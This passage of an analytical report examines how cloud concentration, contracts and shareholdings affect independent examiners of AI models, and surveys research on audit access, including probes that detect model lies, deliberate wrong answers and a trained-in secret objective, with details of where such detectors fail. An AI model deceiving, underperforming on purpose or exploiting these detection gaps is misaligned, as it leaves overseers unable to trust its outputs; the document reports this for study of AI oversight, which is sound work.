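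A similar clause in a contract for cloud machines would prevent unflattering comparisons of the provider's hardware, but it would not obviously stop an examiner from publishing what a model did on that hardware. Terms for access to the model itself are more dangerous. Burnat and Davidson (2026) note in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that companies can negotiate the data and measures an audit uses and the right to publish its results. METR once accepted agreements under which its reports needed the developers' approval.

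Contracts between cloud companies and AI developers can also limit an examiner's options, even when the terms have nothing to do with testing. FTC staff found that several of these partnerships restricted the developer's freedom to work with other clouds. If a developer agrees to sell its model through only one cloud, an examiner that has a dispute with that cloud company can't turn to another cloud and has to go to the developer.

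### Sight of the examiner's questions

When an examiner tests a closed model through an API, its questions arrive on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The developer could keep the questions and train its next model to answer them well, which would make that model look safer or more capable than it is. It could also recognise the examiner's account and handle requests from it with unusual care. An examiner that rents machines to run an open-weight model exposes much less, because the provider normally has no reason to read a customer's data and would usually break its contract by doing so.

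According to the FTC, cloud companies can learn a lot about the developers they invest in, including their models, development methods, customers' usage and revenue. One company described the flow of information as a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI infrastructure. But the partners had agreed to share this information, so it is weak evidence that a provider would spy on an examiner.

Regulators' messages to technology companies have already reached unintended readers. NL Times' *Microsoft accused of leaking Dutch civil servants' names to U.S. government* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the US House of Representatives emails, minutes and invitations without removing Dutch officials' names. The officials worked for the Netherlands' competition and data protection authorities on the Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal and harmful content online. NL Times attributes the disclosure to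 the Cloud Act, a US law on access to data held by American companies.

A subpoena seems the more likely explanation. *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026) says the committee's subpoenas require ten companies to hand over their communications with the European Commission and EU member states. If Microsoft was responding to one of these, it disclosed its own correspondence with the regulators without opening their private files.

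When an examiner sends questions to a company's model, the company receives them too. OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Google's parent company are among the ten, so a similar subpoena could require them to hand over the EU AI Office's letters and perhaps its tests. The threat would again come from a government, which would get the material through the company.

According to reporting cited by the committee, the head of the European Commission's Digital Services Act enforcement team told other regulators that colleagues had moved from email to an encrypted app with self-deleting messages. This supports the idea that officials change their behaviour when they believe someone is watching. But the committee's account describes only a change in how they communicate, and gives no sign that they dropped a case.

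### Shareholdings

A cloud company that owns part of a developer loses money if an examiner's findings lower the developer's value. The FTC staff studied three such partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Together they involved more than $20 billion of investment. In return, the cloud companies received equity, some revenue-sharing rights, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers received discounted compute and promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds.

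Two of the agency's commissioners supported the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). As of August 2025, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

The sums have since become much larger. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company afterwards and Google 13.7%. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting notes it holds into shares. Seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy a combined $26 billion of stock. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

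*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values the two companies' stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price. If an examiner's report took 1% off Anthropic's value, Amazon and Google would lose about $3 billion on paper. They also earn rent from Anthropic. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, though Amazon and Google will receive only part of that.

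Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains. This limits their influence over Anthropic's decisions, including whether to open a model to examiners. But it does little to protect an examiner that rents computing from Amazon, because Amazon can decide whom to serve in its own data centres without a vote at Anthropic. The shares give a provider a motive to hinder the examiner, but it would still have to act through its prices, its contracts or a refusal of service.

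### Withdrawal of service

The International Criminal Court in The Hague, a Microsoft customer, tries people accused of war crimes, genocide and similar offences. According to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on 6 February 2025. In May, the Associated Press report *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) quoted court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft did not respond to the news agency's request for comment.

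In a statement of 28 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It denied ever suspending its services to the court. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays a further claim that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

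Milward went further in February 2026, telling the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off. Microsoft later apologised and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a story in The Register. Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap* describes the inaccuracy as Milward's claim that the court had turned off the account. Microsoft still says it never stopped serving the court.

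Both sides agree that Khan lost the account after American sanctions and that Microsoft took part in the discussions beforehand, but they dispute who disconnected it. The UK department that houses AISI received a parliamentary question about what this meant for its own use of Microsoft products. It mostly declined to comment, citing Microsoft's denial, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025).

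The pressure began in Washington, and nobody has suggested that Microsoft wanted to punish Khan. An American provider might cut off a European or British examiner for the same reason, even if the two had a good relationship and the examiner paid well. The loss could also be harder to repair. Khan found another email service, but an examiner that lost access to a closed American model could not get that model from a Swiss company.

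Companies have also shut out testers on their own initiative. In August 2021 Facebook, now Meta, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, saying they had broken its rules on collecting users' data. In January 2024 Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that Midjourney had banned Southen while he was testing whether its AI image generator would reproduce scenes from films.

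Midjourney's ban is the closer precedent, since Southen was examining an AI model. But he was an individual with no public mandate, and both Midjourney and Facebook were restricting access to their own services. A cloud company would be going further if it denied machines to an examiner because of the examiner's findings about someone else's model. The argument for expecting this rests on analogy.

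### A model of lock-in

Burnat and Davidson have turned a related argument into a mathematical model. In it, a vendor sells an AI system to a customer, and leaving becomes expensive once the customer has built its work around the system. They ask how this affects the vendor's effort to make the system safe.

The vendor moves first and makes two choices. It chooses how open to be to inspection, t, and how much to spend on reducing harm, e. The customer buys only if t reaches a required minimum, and then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. Without any effort by the vendor, harm occurs with probability θ. The vendor's effort lowers that:

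Probability of harm = θ − e (but never below zero)

The vendor pays a penalty only if someone has evidence. The chance that evidence appears grows with openness and monitoring, where α and β set how much each of them helps:

Probability of evidence = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

An independent auditor adds an amount, Δ, to the vendor's exposure. The expected penalty is then the fine multiplied by the probability of harm and by the sum of the evidence term and Δ.

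A customer that finds evidence of harm can recover some of its losses by demanding compensation or threatening to leave, but the threat is less believable when switching costs are high. The model therefore divides the customer's ability to recover losses by 1 + s, where s represents switching costs. A locked-in customer gains less from monitoring, so it monitors less. Evidence becomes rarer, so the vendor expects smaller penalties and spends less on safety.

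The vendor is exactly as open as the rules require, because more openness would cost money and produce more evidence against it. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance", where the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less about the harm than would be best for society.

The paper's worked example sets θ at 0.6, the required openness at 0.2 and the other constants at 1. In this example, the best outcome for society is no harm. The first row below is not in the paper but follows from the same equations.

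| Switching cost (s) | Independent audit (Δ) | Customer's monitoring (m) | Vendor's safety effort (e) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Lock-in makes the problem worse but isn't the underlying cause. Even a customer that can leave for free accepts a 21% chance of harm, because it sees too little and monitoring costs money. A strong enough auditor solves the problem at any level of lock-in. In this example, a Δ of about 0.42 is enough, so the harm in the last row would be zero even if switching cost ten times as much.

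The model has only one vendor and one round, so it leaves out competitors and any reputation the vendor might want to protect. It also assumes that everyone knows how risky the system is. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the table can show the direction of an effect but not its size in any real market.

For an AI examiner, the model's most important assumption is that Δ comes from outside and the vendor can't reduce it. The worry about reliance on providers is that a company might be able to. The model also considers a locked-in customer, while the concern here is a locked-in auditor. Burnat and Davidson recognise that a captured or ceremonial audit adds little to Δ, but they don't model how an audit becomes captured or ceremonial.

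In the worked example, an auditor that starts with a Δ of 1 could lose more than half its strength through dependence on the vendor before any harm returned. For an auditor that starts at 0.42, the slightest loss would leave some harm in place. On this reasoning, dependence matters most for auditors that are already weak.

### Whether retaliation would pay

Milward told MPs that if Microsoft started willingly cutting off customers, "we would not have a business for very long". This is a persuasive reply to fears of open retaliation. Cloud companies sell reliability, and governments and banks are among their largest customers. If Amazon refused to serve AISI after a critical report on Anthropic, every ministry with files on Amazon's servers would notice. Alarm among its other customers would matter far more to Amazon than losing the few million pounds an examiner spends.

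That deterrent depends on people finding out. A provider that put an examiner at the back of a queue, or was slow to fix a fault, could blame the shortage of chips, and that might be true. The consequences of being caught are serious, but the chance of it is low. The benefit is also small, since a two-week delay seldom suppresses a finding. Quiet obstruction is therefore most worthwhile just before a model's release, when even a short delay might prevent a finding from influencing the release decision.

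Competition among providers protects an examiner of open-weight models fairly well, but it protects an examiner of Anthropic's closed models much less. Amazon and Google both resell those models and own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft has agreed to buy shares. An examiner that quarrelled with one of these companies could switch to another, but the new provider would have similar reasons to dislike a bad result.

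An examiner may also hold back before anyone retaliates, as METR did to stay on good terms with developers. A company's fear of losing customers can't prevent this, because the company has done nothing its customers could object to.

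## The case that concentration makes oversight easier

Concentration gives providers power over an examiner, but it may also make developers easier to watch. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, and few companies have that many. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes compute an unusually good place to regulate AI. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such regulation would cover.

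### Why chips are easier to watch than software

The argument rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can download a published algorithm. It is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

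Sastry and colleagues want governments to monitor training as well as use, because a finished model is much harder to track. A copy needs relatively few chips to run, and thieves or foreign governments may ignore rules about its use.

Only the supply-chain property concerns concentration, which is strongest in chip manufacturing. If the five hyperscalers split into fifty companies, their chips would be just as easy to count, and most would still come from TSMC. A government could track them through a register of chip sales, which Sastry and colleagues also discuss. Concentration among cloud companies helps in a narrower way, because fewer firms must keep records of what their customers do and hand those records over.

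### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that regulators use cloud providers roughly as they use banks. Banks must identify their customers, keep records of transactions and report suspicious ones. Under the proposal, a provider would identify any customer renting enough chips to train a leading model, record how much compute it used, and check this against what the customer had declared. The provider would also protect the models on its machines from theft, and could cut off a customer that broke the rules.

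Providers already collect much of the information needed for oversight. They record which chips each customer rented and for how long so they can bill for them, and customers can hardly falsify these records. They also monitor power use and the traffic between chips to keep the machines running. These measurements help distinguish training from inference. Training keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data, with little internet traffic, while a model serving the public sends and receives internet traffic constantly.

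Identifying AI workloads automatically is harder in practice. Heim and colleagues cite software that did so with 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, on a small range of machines. A 5% error rate might be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could also disguise its training run, though this would waste expensive computing time.

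Providers normally don't read a customer's code or data, so their records can support a claim about how much compute a developer used, but can't show whether it ran a particular safety test or what the result was. Secure hardware might eventually let a developer prove the test and its result without trusting the provider.

### Checking a claim about training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A developer close to the line therefore has a reason to understate how much compute it used.

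A provider can estimate the true figure from its records:

Operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, or 1,440 hours, and says its model is below the EU threshold. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Heim and colleagues assume a utilisation of 34% in an example of their own, and the same figure here gives:

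5,000 × 1,440 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.34 ≈ 0.88 × 10^25

At 40% utilisation the total is 1.04 × 10^25 operations, so the claim is false even though it looks true. The bill shows only that the developer could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which isn't enough to settle the matter. The provider would also need to know how hard the chips worked, which it can measure with counters built into them or estimate less exactly from their power use.

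Billing records can still show that a smaller customer did not reach the threshold. If the developer had rented 900 chips for the same 60 days, it would have stayed below the threshold even at full utilisation with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

The result is sensitive to assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed used here, about 38,000 would be enough. Two providers could report quite different figures for the same run unless the regulator specified the method.

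The estimate also covers everything the customer did with the chips. The customer may have spent some of the 60 days on failed experiments or on running finished models, in which case the training run used less compute than the estimate. But the estimate may also miss some training compute, because the developer may have started training the model elsewhere. The Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and each provider sees only its own part.

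A developer could stay below the threshold by splitting a run among several providers, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Concentration helps most here, because a developer whose run is ten times the threshold would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies have that much capacity to rent. But two providers are enough for a run just above the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information to catch such cases, but acknowledge that sharing customer details could raise problems under competition law.

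### What became of the American rules

The United States started to build a reporting system in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models, but not American customers, who were supposed to report their own runs.

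In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the cloud provisions into effect. The rule would generally have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers used the service to train large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

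President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the proposed rule also rested on a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity. But the rule seems to have stalled. The public comment period ended in April 2024, and *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 blog post from the identity-checking company VOVE ID, still describes the final rule as forthcoming.

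In January 2025, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took another approach. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, it told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train certain advanced models for customers based outside a list of approved countries. In May, BIS said it would not enforce some of the rule's new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

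The American rules now in force for cloud computing mainly concern China. In January 2026 the government made customer screening a condition of certain licences to export chips there. The recipient must have "rigorous" procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries.

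A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, is before Congress. The news agency IANS reports in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) that it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

These measures give providers strong reasons to find out who owns their customers. But none requires a provider to tell the government how much compute an American developer used to train a model, so they don't help an examiner check that developer's claims.

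### When the provider is also the developer

A bank's reports on its customers are useful partly because the bank is a separate party. If Google or Meta understated a training run in its own data centres, the same company would also be keeping the records.

Heim and colleagues recognise this problem. They say a company should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal, and they warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a provider and developer are the same firm or close partners. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, inspecting data centres directly, licensing providers, and using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. Inspections would work, but a regulator that has to send its own inspectors loses much of the saving from using providers as intermediaries.

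OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, but often from their own shareholders, so Microsoft would be reporting on OpenAI, and Amazon and Google on Anthropic. Collusion would still be harder between separate companies than within one. Anthropic would need every supplier to falsify its records, and suppliers that compete with Anthropic might want it to be caught.

A regulator could also check a provider's records against outside evidence. The electricity a data centre draws limits how much computing it can do, and a chip maker's sales records show how many chips went there. Google is the hardest case because it designs its own chips, so a regulator would have to ask the companies that manufacture them how many they made.

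### Compute spent after training

Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A developer or user can get better results from a finished model by letting it generate more text before it answers, or by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. The compute this uses doesn't count towards the training total.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. A capable model can therefore fall below the threshold, but it is unclear from this example how much of R1's ability came from compute used after training. Better training methods may explain part of it.

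*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct example of the use of extra compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A regulator that looked only at training would miss this kind of improvement.

The extra computing still happens on chips, so a provider can measure it. But dangerous uses may need far less of it than training does. A team that rents 100 chips for a week uses 700 chip-days, while the training run in the example above used 300,000. From its records, the provider could tell that a small customer was running a model, but not whether the customer was using it to write advertisements or to look for ways to break into a power company.

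Caputo also expects that if developers can improve models without enormous training runs, more companies will be able to build dangerous ones, and regulators will no longer be able to concentrate on a few firms with very large clusters. The EU can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would first have to know which of many models to examine.

### The objections to monitoring in the cloud

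A regulator might respond by asking providers to look for dangerous uses as well as large training runs. Goemans and colleagues consider how this could work and find "major hurdles". Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would have to do some of the monitoring, but they give specific reasons for this conclusion.

One objection is privacy, and Goemans and colleagues cite a judgement that checking cloud customers' identities conflicts with privacy rules, among others. This objection is weak against the original proposal, which covers only a handful of very large customers. Heim and colleagues point out that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on information about companies. The objection is much stronger against inspecting what ordinary customers do, since the records could include people's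 medical questions or a company's unpublished designs.

Monitoring is also difficult at scale. A provider that hosts a model for its customers could automatically scan their requests and keep only those that suggest, say, work on a pathogen. But if a customer rents bare machines and runs its own model, scanning might require secure hardware that is not yet good enough. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable even if the hardware were good enough.

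A provider could instead look for unusual bursts of computing without reading anything. But a burst large enough to help someone find software vulnerabilities may not stand out from legitimate work. Goemans and colleagues think the methods look most promising together. A provider would then inspect particular records only after both a suspicious request and a burst of use, and only if the activity didn't fit a verified customer's legitimate purpose.

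Monitoring of this kind could also expose the examiner's work. An examiner that rents machines to test whether a model gives dangerous biological advice would send the same requests that the monitoring is designed to detect. The provider might then read the test questions or suspend the account. A regulator could register examiners to exempt them from it, but the provider would then know which customers they were.

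### The cost of having few record keepers

Counting the compute in large training runs remains the most practical part of the proposal. It needs little new technology, affects few customers and can expose a false claim about a model's size. It works best as a legal duty with penalties for false records. If cooperation is voluntary, as it was with AISI, a provider can withhold its records when they matter most.

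A regulator has to rely on a provider's records even when the law requires the provider to supply them, because nobody else can directly measure what its chips did. With a hundred equal providers, a regulator would have to collect and check a hundred sets of records, but one false set could hide no more than 1% of the compute, compared with about a quarter for a false set from Google. Concentration therefore makes developers easier to watch but makes the regulator more reliant on the firms that supply the records.

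## What an examiner needs to check different kinds of claim

A cloud provider's records can show roughly how much compute a developer used, but most claims developers make about their models concern other things. A developer may claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, that it treats groups of people alike, that its reported test outputs are real, that it does not deceive its users, or that staff followed the company's own safety procedure. An examiner needs a different mix of resources to check each claim, and plenty of one resource doesn't always make up for a lack of another.

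Examiners and developers argue about model access more than any other resource. An examiner with black-box access sees only the model's answers, while one with white-box access can also look inside the model. Today's leading models are neural networks, which work out an answer in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the layers between the input and the answer are called hidden layers. An examiner who can see the numbers in the hidden layers can learn things that the answer doesn't show.

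Roughly, the five kinds of claim call for the following:

| Claim | Model access | Data | Compute | Documents | Staff and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do something | Answers, from a version that doesn't refuse | Hard tasks with known solutions | Often a lot | Helpful: the developer's own test methods | Subject experts, with time to try several approaches |
| It treats groups alike | Answers are usually enough | Many queries, with each person's group known | Little | Helpful: how customers use the model | A few people for a short time |
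| Its reported outputs are real | Hidden layers, or a copy of the model | A modest number of queries | Little | Helpful: logs of the original test | Little, once the examiner has access |
| It does not deceive | At least one hidden layer | Examples of many kinds of lie | Little for short replies, more for long tasks | Helpful: how the developer trained it | Researchers to build and check the examples |
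| The company followed its procedure | Seldom needed | Seldom needed | Seldom needed | Essential | Interviews, often over weeks |

### Claims that a model cannot do something

A single success disproves the claim that a model cannot do something, but no number of failures can fully prove it. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at breaking into a test computer, an examiner can be fairly confident that its true success rate on this task is below 1%, because a model that succeeded 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of failing every time. That may not be very reassuring, since a criminal who makes 10,000 attempts could still expect almost 100 successes at a rate just under 1%.

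The result also applies only to the method the examiner used. Someone else might get a higher score with better instructions, or with software that lets the model run its code and correct its mistakes. Allowing more tokens per attempt can also raise the score. Checking a capability claim therefore requires people who know both the subject and the model, time to try several approaches, and often a lot of compute.

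Black-box access can be enough if the examiner gets a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as CAISI often does. The developer's notes on its own tests also help, because they can save the examiner from spending its first week on a method the developer already knows is weak.

### Varying access, data and compute together

Companies resist giving examiners more access because it could expose trade secrets or private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) set out to measure how much that access helps an examiner and whether more data or compute could replace it.

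The researchers start with a question whose answer they already know, such as how differently a model treats two groups. They then train a probe, a small neural network that estimates the answer from whatever an examiner would be allowed to see. They imitate examiners with different resources by changing the probe's inputs and size.

Goyal and colleagues vary the examiner's access, data and compute. Access, ℓ, is 0 when the examiner sees only the model's output. Level 1 adds the score or probabilities behind that output, and each further level adds one more hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output. Data, n, is the number of queries the examiner can make. Compute, p, is the number of parameters (weights) in the probe. They train probes at every combination of the three and record the best score for each, P(ℓ, n, p). A cleverer method might do better with the same resources, so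 P is a lower bound on what an examiner could achieve.

Mean absolute error (MAE) measures how well a probe estimates a quantity. It is the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low, so a probe that is off by 0.05 on one model and 0.01 on another has an MAE of 0.03. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe tells two things apart, such as lies and honest replies. It is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

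A level curve joins all the combinations of resources that give the same score, as a contour line on a map joins places of the same height. In the lie-detection experiment, a probe for the language model Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.88 with either 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers or 180 transcripts and one hidden layer. These two combinations lie on practically the same level curve, so an examiner who was denied access to the hidden layer could have made up for it with about 17 times as much data.

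More data can't always make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. If the level curves run parallel to the data axis, adding data doesn't raise the score. For another model, Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers also gave a score of 0.88, but 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. No amount of data that Goyal and colleagues tried could replace the missing layer.

### Claims that a model treats groups alike

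Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women. The difference, 0.15, is its demographic parity gap:

Gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

To study how well an examiner can estimate this gap, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes. Each took in five numbers, one of which marked the person's group. During training, they rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gaps varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested its estimates on 253 others. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries at a time, with the classifier's response to each.

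More queries cut the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The weak effect of access makes sense because the gap in approval rates is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the examiner can already see. The main obstacle is sampling error. If an examiner simply compares approval rates among 50 people from each group, and the rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point requires 5,000 people from each group.

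The evidence for an effect of compute is less convincing. An examiner can subtract one average from another on a laptop, without training any probe. Some of the smallest probes could also barely work. With 100 queries, the probe's input was 5,450 numbers long, so the probes with nominal budgets of 500 and 2,000 parameters both had 5,457 parameters and layers only one unit wide. Part of the gain from "more compute" came from widening those layers.

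If a model is already on sale, an examiner can often check a claim that it treats two groups equally as an ordinary customer. The examiner still needs realistic cases that record each person's group, which may be private data, and the developer must allow thousands of near-identical queries. The examiner also has to decide what equal treatment means. The demographic parity gap compares only approval rates, so it would miss a model that approves both groups at the same rate but makes more mistakes about one of them.

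### Claims that the reported outputs are real

An unfair lender could cheat in such a test by returning the model's response for someone other than the applicant the examiner asked about. Researchers call this "fairwashing", and the second experiment tests how well an examiner could detect it.

Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and produced one honest and one false response to every query. The false responses were hard to spot because, for each query, the researchers chose the substitute most like the original from those the classifier placed in the opposite class with similar confidence. The probe took the original query and the response as input and predicted whether they belonged together.

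A probe given only the classifier's predictions had an average AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or how much data it had. This is because a yes or no looks the same whichever applicant it came from. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains brought the average to only about 0.69, though that figure includes probes with very little data. More queries helped up to around 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

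The first hidden layer is nearest the input, so it probably keeps details of the applicant that later layers discard. Anyone faking the answer would have to invent numbers for every layer, consistent with both the false answer and the real applicant, which is harder than changing a yes to a no.

An examiner needs more access to catch a more skilful cheat. In a side experiment, Goyal and colleagues used the most similar applicant with the opposite prediction as the substitute, without matching the confidence of the predictions. These substitutes were close to the boundary between yes and no, so the raw score alone was enough to catch nearly all of them.

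An examiner with a copy of the model doesn't need a probe, because it can run the query itself and compare the answers. But it has to make sure the copy is the same model the developer sells.

### Claims that a model does not deceive

Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters for their third experiment. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model gets the same statement right under neutral conditions, which excludes honest mistakes.

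The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions. These are its average AUROC scores across the four models, using the largest probe:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

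An examiner with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did better (0.92) than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). On Mistral, however, the larger set of transcripts without hidden layers beat the smaller set with one. Access to further hidden layers added little, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. With a smaller probe, text alone worked much better on Gemma (0.91) than on Mistral (0.78). A rule that sets how much access examiners get based on trials of one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

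Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on. In the first, a user announces a plan to do harm and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In the second, the model deliberately picks the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question. In the third, it misdescribes its own character. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance.

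Training on 3,000 transcripts of the original lie instead of 100 made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse at detecting the new lies, lowering their scores by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. They may have learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie, rather than lying in general. The results for Llama fit this explanation, because its score fell least on lies about its own character, where the instructions can also tell the model to lie.

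When a developer says its model doesn't deceive people, the claim covers every kind of lie, including ones nobody has thought of, so a good score on familiar kinds is weak evidence for it. An examiner would learn more from varied examples than from a very large set of one type. But researchers have to build each type by hand, and they have to establish what the model "believes" before they can call a reply a lie.

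Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. About half the replies in this experiment were lies. Suppose instead that one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and that a detector catches 95% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Among a million replies, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 lies and flag nearly 50,000 honest replies. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, and staff would have to sort through the rest.

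Some examiners may need more than access to a model's hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which teams looked for a secret objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not.

### How far these results carry over

The classifiers in the first two experiments had only 865 parameters each, while the smallest of the four language models had 24 billion. Throughout, "compute" referred only to the size of the examiner's probe and excluded the computation needed to run the model under examination. Goyal and colleagues say that their curves don't represent all audits, and that larger models and other tasks need study.

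The finding that outputs are enough to measure a fairness gap should hold for models of any size, because the outputs define the gap. With a chatbot, though, someone first has to turn free text into something countable. The finding that predictions alone can't expose a swapped response should also hold for any system that only outputs yes or no. It probably doesn't extend to chatbots in the same form, because a long answer to the wrong question is easy to notice. A developer that wanted to cheat with a chatbot would more likely send the right question to a safer model, which the experiment did not test.

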